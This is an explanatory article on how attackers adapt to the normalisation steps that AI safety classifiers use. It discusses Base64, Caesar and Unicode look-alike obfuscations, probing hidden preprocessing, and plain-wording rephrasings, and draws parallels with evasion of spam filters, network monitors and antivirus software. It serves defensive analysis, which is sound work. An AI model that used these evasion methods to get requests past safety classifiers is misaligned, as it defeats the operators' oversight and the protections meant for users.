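# Why attackers adapt to the normalisation steps of AI safety classifiers

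## What are safety classifiers, and what does normalising their input mean?

A safety classifier is a model or a set of rules that labels text as allowed or not allowed. Companies that offer a large language model to the public often use one classifier to check what people send to the model and another to check what the model sends back. The system blocks anything that either classifier labels as not allowed. The target model is the language model that the classifiers protect and that an attacker wants an answer from.

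A person can write a forbidden request in look-alike letters, in Base64 (a standard way of writing computer data in plain letters and digits) or in a language that the classifier handles badly, and the target model may still work out what it means. Such a rewriting is called an obfuscation. It hides the content from the classifier, but the target model or the user can still recover it. Developers respond with normalisation steps, which are fixed operations that rewrite text into a standard form before the classifier labels it. If these steps block one obfuscation, an attacker can try another, so the value of normalisation depends a good deal on how hard it is to switch.

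### The path of a message

Suppose someone types a message to a chatbot that has all of these parts. The message goes through the normalisation steps, and the input classifier labels the result. If the label is "not allowed", the user gets a notice and nothing further happens. Otherwise, the target model receives the message, the earlier conversation and the operator's instructions, and starts to write a reply. The output classifier checks the reply, and the user receives whatever passes.

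Each part works from different information. The input classifier has the request but must judge it before any reply exists. An output classifier that receives only the reply doesn't have the question, so it can't tell what "yes, the second one" refers to. An exchange classifier avoids this problem by judging the reply together with the request. The target model has the whole conversation. It is often also more capable than the classifiers, because the operator pays to run them on every message and so has a reason to keep them small.

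*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Both are language models with extra training for this task. The input classifier reads the entire input at once. The output classifier runs while the target model is writing. After every token (a word or a fragment of one), it estimates from the reply so far whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off when the estimate crosses a threshold. To train it, the researchers labelled whole replies and penalised wrong estimates at every token, which encourages it to flag harmful replies early. Their later, improved pair increased the computation needed to answer by 23.7%.

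How the parts are connected matters too. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack strategy that works on most or all forbidden requests in a domain. One report looked like a success until Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens of a reply after the output classifier had flagged it.

### How classifiers differ from trained refusals

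Target models also refuse some requests on their own. Developers train them to do this with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of replies steer the training. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls this an internal defence, and calls a classifier outside the model an external defence. It represents the classifier as a function that takes a prompt and returns "safe" or "unsafe".

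Yang and colleagues worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator that runs a customer assistant on a language model. A firm like this usually cannot retrain a closed model that belongs to someone else, and retraining is expensive even where it is possible, but the firm can put an external classifier in front of the model. The gain can be large. In an automated test by Sharma and colleagues, the system with classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of training, while the model without classifiers refused 14%. The developer ran this test itself, and no human attacker adapted the attempts to the defence.

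Normalisation matters for an external classifier because the classifier is separate from the target model, and the two can differ in what text they are able to interpret. When a target model refuses a request, the same network has both interpreted the request and produced the refusal. Yang and colleagues found that encoded or translated prompts easily get past Llama Guard, an 8-billion-parameter classifier trained on unsafe prompts in English, although a larger target model may interpret them without trouble. Trained refusals also have weaknesses, and normalising the classifier's input does not fix them. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that drew harmful answers from GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 despite this training.

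### Notation

A few symbols make the later arguments shorter.

- *x* is the request in its plain form.
- *t* is the obfuscation, so *t(x)* is the text that the attacker actually sends.
- *N* is the normaliser, meaning all the normalisation steps in the order in which they run.
- *C* is the classifier, which returns "allowed" or "not allowed".
- *M* is the target model, and *M(t(x))* is its reply to the obfuscated text.

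For example, a toy classifier *C* might have a single rule that blocks the word "hello". If the request *x* is "hello" and *t* is Base64 encoding, then *t(x)* is "aGVsbG8=". Without a normaliser, *C* finds no "hello" in that string and lets it through, and a target model that can decode Base64 returns the greeting. If the normaliser *N* is a Base64 decoder, it turns the string back into "hello" and *C* blocks it.

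In general, an obfuscation *t* gets past the input side when *C(x)* is "not allowed", *C(N(t(x)))* is "allowed", and *M(t(x))* still answers *x*. The normaliser defeats *t* when *C(N(t(x)))* = *C(x)*. This is a weaker condition than *N(t(x))* = *x*. For example, if *N* returned "hello hello", the toy classifier would block that too. For an ordinary, unobfuscated message *z*, *C(N(z))* should also equal *C(z)*, but a normaliser that discards information can break this condition.

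The notation leaves open whether the target model *M* receives *N(t(x))* or *t(x)*. If the system passes on *N(t(x))*, the classifier and the target model receive the same text, but normalisation will change a Base64 string that a programmer pastes in to ask about. If the system passes on *t(x)*, the user's text stays intact, but the classifier and the target model receive different texts. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends treating decoded or transformed text as untrusted until a classifier has labelled it again. This matters most when the target model does the decoding itself, because the plain text then doesn't exist until after the input classifier has run.

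A target model can also write its reply in an encoded form that the user then decodes, so an operator may want to normalise replies as well as inputs. Sharma and colleagues addressed this problem by training their input classifier to block messages that try to set up coded communication, or that ask for a reply nobody could interpret without seeing the request.

### Four kinds of normalisation step

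| Kind | What it does | Text in | Text out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character folding | Replaces variant characters with standard ones, or deletes invisible ones, according to a table | ｈｅｌｌｏ | hello |
| Decoder | Detects one known encoding or cipher and reverses it | aGVsbG8= | hello |
| Translation or paraphrase | Puts the text into the classifier's main language, or into ordinary wording | sawubona (Zulu) | hello |
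| Learned rewriting | Has a model restate what the text appears to mean | hullo thar | hello there |

Character folding is the most predictable of these steps because it follows a published table, so anyone can check in advance what it will do to a given string.

A decoder must detect encoded text and reverse the encoding. Reversing it is the easier job. Base64 has exactly one inverse. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places, so a shift of three turns "hello" into "khoor". There are only 25 possible shifts, and a program can try them all. Detection is harder because ordinary words can also be valid encoded text. The English word "help" is a valid Base64 string, so the decoder needs a way to judge whether the decoded result looks like language or noise.

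Translation covers a much larger range of inputs but is inexact, since two translation systems may render the same sentence differently and a classifier may label the results differently. Yang and colleagues combined both approaches by putting a Base64 decoder, a Caesar decryptor and a language detector linked to Google's translation service in front of Llama Guard, so that the classifier receives English wherever possible.

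Developers can also change the classifier instead of rewriting the text. Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased their training examples so that the classifier learned to label the variants directly. In the notation above, they tried to make *C(t(x))* equal *C(x)* for many *t* without relying on *N*.

Learned rewriting, in which a model restates the input, handles the widest range of altered text, including spellings such as "hullo thar" that no lookup table contains. It is also the hardest method to predict, because the model has to process the attacker's text to restate it, and that text can influence the restatement.

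### The word "hello" in Unicode

Character folding is a less settled problem than developers often assume. The Unicode standard gives every character a number, called a code point, and version 18.0 of September 2026 covers 172,808 characters. Many of them look alike or differ only in style. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), or Standard Annex 15, defines four standard forms for text. NFC and NFD unify only characters that should always look and behave the same, such as Ç stored as one code point or as a C plus a cedilla. NFKC also folds what the annex calls compatibility variants, including ligatures, superscripts, circled digits and characters that differ only in width.

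Full-width letters, which East Asian typography uses to fit Latin text into a grid of square characters, belong to that last group, so NFKC turns ｈｅｌｌｏ into "hello".

If someone replaces the final letter with the Cyrillic о (U+043E), the word looks the same on most screens, and NFKC leaves it unchanged. Compatibility equivalence links characters that stand for the same abstract character, but the Cyrillic о is a letter from a different alphabet that has the same shape. NFKC also doesn't remove a zero-width space (U+200B), an invisible character that marks where a line may break, if someone puts one between the two l's. The toy classifier would miss both spellings.

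Another procedure handles them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), Technical Standard 39, defines the "skeleton" of a string. For left-to-right text such as this the computation has four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD, which splits accented letters into a base letter and its marks.
2. Delete every character that has the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, according to a table of look-alikes.
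4. Convert to NFD again.

Step 2 removes the zero-width space. The Default Ignorable property marks characters that software should hide unless it supports them, and UnicodeFYI's glossary page *Default Ignorable* lists the zero-width space among them. Step 3 changes the Cyrillic о to a Latin o. The standard's example pairs the Latin word "scope" with an identical-looking string of Cyrillic letters, which includes both the о and the е that a disguised "hello" might use.

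A third option, NFKC_Casefold, lies between the two. The Unicode Consortium's documentation of its character database defines it as a mapping for comparing identifiers without regard to case. It also deletes the ignorable characters, but it has no table of look-alikes.

| Spelling of "hello" | After NFKC | After NFKC_Casefold | After NFKC, then skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | hello | hello | hello |
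| Cyrillic о at the end | unchanged | unchanged | hello |
| Zero-width space inside | unchanged | hello | hello |

Not every classifier should run on skeletons. The Unicode Consortium designed them for comparing two strings, says that they are not intended for display, and likens them to a hash code, a computed value that serves only for matching. The look-alike table turns the digit 1 into a small l, for instance. This does no harm to a word list, because the developer can compute the skeleton of each listed word and compare it with the skeleton of the input. But it can cause problems for a learned classifier that expects ordinary prose. paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, also says that the table, which has about 6,565 entries, is for detection, and that it contradicts NFKC in a few places. The Consortium advises against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary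 text, too.

Folding can also fail because of how it is implemented. According to the annex, joining two normalised strings can produce a string that is not normalised, so a system that assembles a prompt from several pieces should normalise the assembled text. Software built on an older version of Unicode may fail to fold characters that a later version added, and version 18.0 added 13,007. Variation selectors are invisible characters that choose between forms of the preceding character. When the Unicode Consortium announced version 18.0, it recommended that software make irregular uses of them visible, because research had shown that sequences of them can be used to attack AI applications.

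All four normalisation forms leave "aGVsbG8=" unchanged because they don't alter ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. Only a step that decodes Base64 will reveal the text it encodes.

### What the attacker knows and observes

An attacker with full knowledge of the design knows which steps *N* contains and perhaps has a copy of *C*. This is realistic because Yang and colleagues published their scripts and data, so anyone who faces an unmodified copy of their system can see which encodings it reverses and test ideas in private. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper to protect their system. Partial knowledge is also common. Yang and colleagues describe a "grey-box" attacker who can work out likely failures from technical documentation or from knowing which model the system uses.

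Attackers without such knowledge depend on the system's response to each attempt. Some systems return a score, such as 0.91 for "probably harmful". From the score, an attacker can tell whether a small change made the text look more or less suspicious, even when the system blocks both versions. Other systems reveal only whether they blocked the message. That gives the attacker at most one bit of information per attempt, compared with up to 6.7 bits for a score from 0 to 1 with two decimals. The useful information may be less than one bit, because a refusal can come from the target model's own training, and the attacker cannot always tell which part of the system produced it. Yang and colleagues' "black-box" attacker works by trial and error under these conditions.

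In the toy example, someone who knows that *N* contains only a Base64 decoder can tell without sending any messages that "khoor" will pass, whereas someone who sees only blocked messages has to find that out by trying.

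## Why do attackers change their obfuscation when a decoder is added?

Adding a decoder to the classifier doesn't change the target model, which can still read whatever it could before. An attacker whose Base64 messages stop getting through can therefore write the same request another way, if that doesn't take too much effort. Computer scientists who studied spam filters worked out much of the theory in the 2000s, and most of it applies to safety classifiers.

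### Two conditions

An obfuscation *t* of a forbidden request *x* is useful to an attacker only if it meets two conditions at the same time:

- **Passing:** *C(N(t(x)))* is "allowed", so the classifier lets the text through after the normaliser has run.
- **Recovery:** the target model *M*, given *t(x)*, still works out *x*.

If the toy classifier blocks "hello" and its normaliser contains only a Base64 decoder, "aGVsbG8=" meets the recovery condition but not the passing condition. "khoor" meets both if the target model can undo a Caesar cipher. If the attacker privately decides that "7" stands for "hello", the message "7" passes, but recovery fails because the target model has no way to decode it.

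*S(N)* is the set of obfuscations that meet both conditions when the normaliser is *N*. If the operator adds a Caesar decoder, only "khoor" drops out of *S(N)*, because it no longer passes. The recovery condition depends on the target model, and no decoder affects it as long as the system gives the target model the original text. The same reasoning applies to encoded replies, except that the output classifier has to allow the text and the user has to recover it.

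The attacker needs only one obfuscation in *S(N)*, and a sensible attacker uses the least burdensome. The burden includes the time it takes to find the obfuscation and write the message, the risk of losing an account, and any drop in the quality of the target model's answer, which researchers have since measured. Let *p(N)* be the burden of the least burdensome obfuscation in *S(N)*, and *v* the value of a successful answer to the attacker. The attack is worth making when *p(N)* is less than *v*. A working decoder never lowers *p(N)*, and raises it only if it removes the obfuscation that was least burdensome at the time.

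### An illustrative example

This example uses invented numbers. An attacker knows five obfuscations that the target model can undo, *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃, *t*₅ and *t*₈, and each subscript is the number of hours of work that obfuscation takes. A successful answer is worth 4 hours of work to the attacker. The classifier misses all five obfuscations unless the operator adds a decoder for them, and every decoder works perfectly.

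| Decoders in place | Blocked in a static test | Cheapest obfuscation left | Attacker's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 | *t*₁ | 4 − 1 = 3 | Attack succeeds |
| For *t*₁ and *t*₂ | 2 of 5 | *t*₃ | 4 − 3 = 1 | Attack succeeds |
| For *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ | 3 of 5 | *t*₅ | 4 − 5 = −1 | Attacker gives up |

A static test evaluates a defence on a fixed list of attacks, chosen without regard to that defence. Here the test consists of sending all five obfuscations and counting how many the system blocks. Two decoders raise the score from 0% to 40%, but the attacker still succeeds just as often as before, with more effort. A third decoder raises the score by only another 20 points, but it stops the attack altogether.

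A system can also score high on the static test and provide no protection. If the operator builds decoders for *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₅ and *t*₈, the system blocks four of the five obfuscations, the best score so far, but the attacker still gets the answer by using the fifth, which takes 3 units of effort. The test weights every obfuscation on the list equally, while the attacker cares only about the easiest one that isn't blocked.

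The decoders for *t*₁ and *t*₂ still help. They triple the effort this attacker needs, and someone for whom the answer is worth an effort of only 2.5 would give up. If many people attack a system and value success differently, each increase in the effort required will deter some of them. But those who want the answer most will continue, and for a dangerous subject these may well be the people the operator was most worried about.

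The operator's records can be misleading. After the operator adds decoders for *t*₁ and *t*₂, the system blocks a few more messages of those kinds and then receives hardly any. The records would look the same whether the attacker had given up or switched to *t*₃, because the classifier labels *t*₃ messages as allowed and nobody has a reason to look at them.

### Costs in the theory of spam filtering

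*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) formalises the rule that an attacker uses the easiest disguise, or none. It describes spam filtering as a game between a Classifier and an Adversary. Each feature of a message that the Adversary changes, such as a word that it adds or replaces, has a cost. The lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message past the filter is the message's "minimum cost camouflage". The Adversary makes those changes if they cost less than it gains by getting through, and otherwise sends the message unaltered. As Dalvi and colleagues point out, a spammer won't rewrite an email so heavily that it no longer helps to sell the product. This corresponds to the recovery condition, which one can add to the game by giving an infinite cost to any obfuscation that the target model can't undo.

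Dalvi and colleagues tested an ordinary spam filter of the time on a collection of emails that included 481 spam messages. The filter, a naive Bayes classifier that adds up the evidence from individual words, missed 94 of the spam messages. When the Adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481.

They also built a filter that took the Adversary's best strategy into account, and it missed only 93 of the altered messages. The Adversary had chosen its changes to defeat the ordinary filter and didn't know that a new one was in use, so this result doesn't show a full recovery. It measures performance just after a defence improves, before anyone has reacted. An operator who adds a decoder and tests it on last month's attacks is also measuring performance before attackers adapt.

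Dalvi and colleagues then let both sides keep adjusting. In the version with added words, the players never settled into an equilibrium, a state in which neither gains by changing strategy alone. The filter learned to treat the words the Adversary was adding as suspicious, and the Adversary switched to others. Once spam no longer contained the earlier words, the filter stopped treating them as suspicious, and the Adversary went back to them. Decoders should behave differently, because a Base64 decoder keeps working even when people stop sending Base64. As long as the operator leaves it in place, the attacker has to look for a new obfuscation and can't just wait for Base64 to work again.

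A weakness of this model is its assumption that both players have complete information about each other. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and asked how well an attacker could do by experiment alone. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows, can submit further messages, and learns only whether each is blocked. The attacker aims for the "minimal adversarial cost", the lowest cost of any message that the filter allows, which plays the same role as *p(N)* above.

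Lowd and Meek simulated this against two filters they had trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. The attack failed to get started in 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other. In more than half of the remaining runs, the attacker's disguise was at most 17% larger than the smallest one that would have worked, and it was never more than 50% larger. The attacker needed a median of about 9,000 to 261,000 attempts, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker could use.

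Nobody would type 9,000 messages into a chatbot by hand, but Lowd and Meek chose their procedure because it was easy to analyse, and they expected that an attacker with some knowledge of the subject could manage with far fewer. Their attacker was also looking for something close to the best possible disguise among thousands of words. An attacker who has a short list of familiar obfuscations, and who will accept any that takes less effort than the answer is worth, has far fewer options to search. In the example with decoders for *t*₁ and *t*₂, starting with the easiest obfuscation and working up takes three attempts.

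### The defender moves first

An operator has to choose the normalisation steps before the attacks on them arrive. The attacker can then study the system, or at least test inputs on it, and choose an obfuscation accordingly. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the leader (here, the operator) commits first and the follower (the attacker) sees that choice and responds.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied the idea to spam. Earlier work, including some of their own, had assumed that both sides choose at the same time without seeing each other's choice. Brückner and Scheffer point out that this assumption fails when a spammer can probe the filter, and that a defender who relies on it loses any guarantee of having chosen well. In their version the defender is the leader and chooses a filter by working out how the sender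 would best respond to each possible one, then picking the one that does best against that response. Vorobeychik, in *Adversarial AI*, describes the same sequence in models for physical security, some of which have been used in practice. In these models, a defender first assigns protection to a set of targets, and an attacker then picks the best attack on what is left.

For the five obfuscations, the operator can reason backwards from the attacker's best response to each set of decoders. With no decoders, the attacker uses *t*₁. With decoders for *t*₁ and *t*₂, the attacker uses *t*₃. With decoders for *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the attacker's best response is to do nothing, and no smaller set of decoders achieves this. The operator therefore doesn't need decoders for *t*₅ and *t*₈, even though the classifier would miss both.

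That conclusion depends on the attacker caring how much effort an attack takes. Against someone who will put in any amount of effort, the operator would need all five decoders. Brückner and Scheffer warn that planning for such an opponent is often too pessimistic, since a fraudster wants to make money, and that goal isn't the exact opposite of an email provider's. For safety classifiers, whether it is too pessimistic probably depends on the subject. A person with a serious plan may spend an afternoon on an attempt that a bored user would drop.

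Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four collections of real email, training on old messages and testing on later ones. On the three collections that spanned about three to seven years, their two best Stackelberg filters did better than standard filters that assumed the future would resemble the past. On the fourth, which covered about three months, most of the methods did about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer think the senders' behaviour had hardly changed in that time. These results support the idea that planning for senders' reactions helps, but they don't show how senders would have reacted to these particular filters, because the senders never encountered them.

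The mathematics also fits encodings less well than it fits word counts. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) note that Brückner and Scheffer's method requires unrestricted features, roughly meaning that a sender can shift a message by any amount in any direction, and that few methods handle features that are simply present or absent. The choice between Base64 and a Caesar cipher involves features of the latter kind. The order of play and the backward reasoning still apply to decoders, but the formulas for computing the best filter do not.

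An operator can respond by adding another decoder. This starts a new round in which the operator again commits first. Between updates, the normaliser stays fixed while any number of people look for a way round it.

### How attackers learn which steps exist

DecipherGuard's published code lists its decoders. When an attacker can't read such a list, they have to infer it from which messages the system blocks. The best evidence on how much they can learn this way comes from image classifiers. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) found that an unknown preparation step in front of an image classifier made existing attacks up to seven times less effective, but a few hundred queries were often enough to identify the step, after which the attacks regained most of their effectiveness. For most of the publicly hosted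 models tested, the details of the preparation step were available anyway.

This result may not fully apply to text. Image classifiers mostly use a few standard operations, such as resizing and cropping, so an outsider has few guesses to check. Text decoders are similar, because the popular encodings are well known and a system either has a decoder for each one or doesn't. A learned rewriting step would be harder to identify, since it has no short description. The image systems also gave a clear answer to every query, whereas a chatbot may refuse for several reasons or give different answers to the same message. The study is good evidence that hiding a standard step doesn't protect it for long, but weaker evidence of how many messages it would take to detect a text decoder.

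Attackers also learn from each other. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* that skilled people routinely find attacks that work against leading models and their defences, and that these attacks often appear on social media and in organised contests. Someone who copies a working prompt from a forum doesn't need to know what a normaliser is, because another person has already done the trial and error. If the prompt stops working, they can probably find a new one there.

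### Should the operator keep the steps secret?

Cryptographers have long objected to relying on secrecy for security, although it seems sensible to tell attackers as little as possible if they respond to what they know about the system. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nasr and colleagues apply the same standard to defences for language models. They hold that an evaluation should assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence and not the limits of whoever tested it.

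Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system to depend on a secret key, but a list of decoders makes a very poor key. Suppose there are 20 well-known encodings and the operator has chosen decoders for some of them. That gives 2²⁰ possible lists, or about a million, but an attacker can test the decoders one at a time, so in the ideal case 20 messages reveal the whole list. An attacker who wants only one gap can stop as soon as one turns up. A modern 128-bit key, by contrast, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a wrong guess doesn't reveal which parts of it were right. The owner of a stolen key can also replace it with another that is just as good, whereas an operator can't swap one list of decoders for an equally good one, because removing a decoder exposes the encoding it handled.

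Keeping the decoders secret does help the operator. In the example, suppose that the operator has decoders for *t*₁ and *t*₂ and tells nobody, and that failed attempts count towards the attacker's total effort. The attacker starts with the obfuscation that takes the least effort, spends 1 and fails, spends 2 and fails, then spends 3 and succeeds. The total is 6 for an answer worth 4, a loss of 2. An attacker who knew which decoders were in place would have spent 3 and gained 1. Someone who wanted a single answer and foresaw the loss would not try.

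An attacker who wants ten answers would still go ahead. Ten successes bring a gain of 10, and the failed attempts subtract 3 only once, leaving 7. If this attacker then posts the finding online, everyone else can start with *t*₃. Secrecy therefore makes only the first success harder.

The delay is longer if the operator watches for people who are experimenting. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, notes that attacks with full knowledge of a classifier tend to be more efficient than attacks without it, sometimes by a factor of about ten, and that a service may stop answering a computer that sends suspiciously many queries. *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a review with the same title as Lowd and Meek's paper, argues that random probing should be easy to spot even when the attacker spreads it over many machines that each send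 as few as ten queries, because random inputs don't look like a normal customer's. This is plausible for random inputs but less convincing for a person who sends a handful of readable messages, some of them encoded, since programmers and puzzle-solvers do that too.

Frequent changes could also help, if what an attacker learned about last month's system no longer applied to this month's. Lowd and Meek raised this as an open question about spam filters that their owners retrain often. Frequent changes seem unlikely to help with decoders if the operator only adds new ones, because an attacker can keep using the same obfuscation until the operator adds a decoder for it.

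So an operator has good reason not to publish its list of decoders, as Anthropic had when it left details of its classifiers out of its paper. But the operator should not count that secrecy as part of the defence's strength. If the decoders protect the target model only while the list is secret, the operator should expect the protection to end, and will not control when.

### Plain wording

The attacker doesn't have to use an encoding. With the toy classifier, a person could ask the target model for "the word people usually say when they answer the phone". The request contains no unusual characters and nothing to decode, so every decoder leaves it unchanged, and the classifier finds no "hello" in it. The target model can still interpret it. In the notation, *N(t(x))* = *t(x)*, so the passing condition is simply that *C(t(x))* is "allowed". Whether the request passes then depends on how well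 the classifier can identify what the text means.

Dalvi and colleagues tested a version of this in 2004. In one of their scenarios, the Adversary could only replace words with synonyms, up to 20 in each message, which roughly preserved the meaning. The ordinary filter missed 408 of the 481 spam messages, compared with 94 before the changes. The filter that anticipated the Adversary missed 164, more than it did when the Adversary added words. Both filters judged messages by their individual words, and a language model trained as a classifier should be much harder to fool by swapping "cheap" for "inexpensive". Its decisions can still depend on wording, however. Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve published defences they tested, and they print successful attacks written in ordinary English prose.

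Plain wording also has drawbacks for the attacker. The request has to seem harmless to the classifier but be clear enough for the target model to give the answer the attacker wants, and a vague question tends to get a vague answer. The reply may also expose the attack. In the toy case, the target model would answer "hello", and an output classifier with the same rule would block it.

Still, the option limits what decoders can achieve. Suppose that in the example the attacker can also find a plain rewording at a cost of 3.5. With decoders for *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the attacker's lowest cost is then 3.5 instead of 5. This is less than the 4 that the answer is worth, so the attack goes ahead after all. Adding decoders for *t*₅ and *t*₈ would make no difference. Adding decoders can't raise the attacker's cost above that of a rewording that the classifier misses. To make such a rewording cost more,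 the operator has to improve the classifier.

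## Did earlier security filters go through the same cycle?

Filters for network traffic, program files, email and online comments all gained normalisation steps to undo disguises, but in all four cases attackers switched to other disguises. Defenders made the most progress when they changed what the receiver got, or when they began to judge something harder to disguise than text.

### Network intrusion detection

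A network intrusion detection system, or monitor for short, watches the traffic that enters an organisation's network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Many monitors search for strings of characters found in known attacks. Computers send data in numbered pieces called packets, which can arrive out of order or twice, or be split into smaller fragments on the way. The receiving machine puts the pieces back together, and the monitor has to do the same with its own copy before searching it. This reassembly is a normalisation step.

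Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed that the monitor and the receiver can end up with different data. Suppose someone sends "hello" but transmits the first letter twice, first as "h" and later as "j". Some operating systems keep the first version and others keep the later one. If the monitor keeps the later version and the receiver keeps the first, the monitor searches "jello" while the receiver gets "hello". Neither the IPv4 nor the TCP protocol specification defines which version to keep.

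Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial products by sending a string that forms part of an attack on web servers. As a control, they used an ordinary FreeBSD computer to record how a real receiver handled the same packets. All four products reported the string when it arrived in the usual way, but none reported it in any of the fragmentation tests that they could run, although the FreeBSD machine could reassemble it. One product reassembled fragments when they tested that function separately, but it still failed to detect attack strings in fragmented traffic.

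Better programming could fix many of these faults. But Ptacek and Newsham argued that one problem would remain, because the packets don't contain enough information to determine what the receiver will do with them. For instance, a machine that has run out of memory discards incoming packets, and a monitor elsewhere on the network can't easily detect this.

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, considered three remedies before proposing their own. An organisation can run the detection software on every receiving machine, which removes the ambiguity but gives up watching a whole site cheaply from a few points. It can keep a database of how each machine handles odd packets, which is a very large job. Or the monitor can follow every possible interpretation at once, which works if there are only two, but the number can double with each ambiguous packet. In their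 example, four positions in a word each have two candidate letters, which gives 2⁴ = 16 readings, including "root", "nice" and "rice", and thirty such positions would give more than a billion.

One proposed defence was a traffic normaliser, a machine that rewrites traffic before it reaches the monitor or the receiver. If one letter of a message arrives in two versions, the normaliser can replace the later version with the earlier one, so that the monitor and the receiver both get "hello".

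Putting a normaliser in the traffic's path is stronger than normalising only the monitor's copy. Let *y* be the traffic that someone sends and *R(y)* the data that the receiver extracts from it. A monitor that normalises its own copy searches *N(y)*, which is the right text only if *N(y)* = *R(y)*, so its designers have to predict *R* for every kind of receiver on the network and every strange *y* that an attacker might construct. With a normaliser in the path, the receiver extracts *R(N(y))* instead, so *N* only has to produce traffic that every receiver interprets in the same way. It doesn't have to match the version of a letter that the receiver would have kept. If it keeps the "j" where the receiver would have kept the "h", the receiver also gets "jello" instead of the hidden word.

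If an attacker crashes a monitor that only listens, traffic keeps flowing uninspected. But a normaliser sits in the traffic's path, so overloading it can hold traffic back. Handley and colleagues warn that an attacker may exploit this to cut off legitimate connections.

"Network Intrusion Detection: Evasion, Traffic Normalization, and End-to-End Protocol Semantics" (2001) lists 73 possible normalisations, found by checking packet headers field by field for ambiguities. Its program performed 54 of them. On a computer that cost less than $1,000, the program processed a recording of real traffic at about 101,000 packets per second, and the paper concludes that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a two-way 100-megabit-per-second connection. Some of the normalisations break legitimate uses. For example, a normaliser can raise the limit on how many machines may forward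 a packet, to make sure that the packet reaches the receiver. This breaks the diagnostic program traceroute, which works by sending packets with low limits.

Traffic normalisers also could not remove every ambiguity. TCP lets a sender mark a character as urgent. If someone sends "robot" with the "b" marked, the receiving application gets either "robot" or "root", depending on one of its settings, and the traffic doesn't reveal which. Handley and colleagues thought this case mattered little in practice, because all the protocols they knew of kept the setting fixed for a whole connection, so a monitor could follow both readings.

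The mismatch between monitors and receivers has persisted for more than two decades since the proposal. Two popular monitors, Snort and Suricata, instead adopted a version of the database, in which the administrator can record each machine's operating system for the monitor to imitate. Their descriptions of how operating systems behave are based on work from 2005 and 2007. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, found that Windows and Linux had since changed how they treat some overlapping IPv4 fragments. They listed all nine ways two pieces of data can overlap and compared the monitors with four families of operating system under three protocols. Of the 12 combinations of system and protocol, Suricata differed from the real system in 9 and Snort in 6.

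Many of those differences were small. Snort and Suricata each got only one of 36 cases wrong under TCP, and Snort's errors with IP fragments would have let someone set off false alarms but not hide an attack. Zeek, the third monitor that Aubard and colleagues tested, uses a single rule for all receivers and got 28 of 36 cases wrong under the newer protocol IPv6. So imitating the receiver helps, but it needs continual maintenance. Agreement on simple cases also doesn't guarantee agreement on harder ones. According to *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025), Snort and Suricata matched recent versions of Windows, Debian and OpenBSD on every TCP test with two overlapping pieces. With three pieces, every pairing of monitor and operating system except Snort with Windows differed on some tests.

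### Antivirus software

Early antivirus programs searched files for byte sequences from known malware. Malware writers responded with packers, tools that compress or encrypt a program and attach a short unpacking routine. The file on disk then contains little that a scanner can recognise. When someone opens the file, the routine restores the original program in memory and runs it.

At first, antivirus companies wrote a separate unpacker for each known packer. These unpackers were decoders, and they worked as long as new packers appeared slowly. By 2006, when Stepan's *Improving proactive detection of packed malware* was published, malware writers had a large choice of packing tools and more were appearing every month, so a company that wrote its unpackers by hand was always behind.

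Researchers therefore looked for a generic unpacker. A packed program has to unpack itself to run, so an analyst can let it do so under controlled conditions and collect the result. Stepan, at Microsoft, proposed doing this with dynamic translation, which converts a suspect program's instructions into equivalent ones that the scanner can run safely. *PolyUnpack* (Royal, Halpin and colleagues, 2006) automated the extraction differently. It first models the code visible in the file, then runs the program and compares the instructions executed with that model. Any instructions missing from the model must have been created during the run, so the tool extracts them as hidden code.

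Unlike a collection of unpackers, this approach doesn't require anyone to have seen the packer before. But Royal and colleagues also proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it unpacks itself, and malware writers found more practical obstacles. Some malware checks whether it is running inside an analysis tool and, if so, does nothing harmful. *Automatic Static Unpacking of Malware Binaries*, by Coogan, Debray and colleagues, also mentions "time bombs" and "logic bombs", which keep the malicious code inactive until a certain date or condition. Coogan and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by analysing the unpacking routine instead of running it. Other packers added further layers, so removing the outermost one only exposed another packed program. *SoK: Deep Packer Inspection*, a 2015 review by Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues, warned that generic unpackers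 commonly rely on assumptions that the packers in use may not satisfy.

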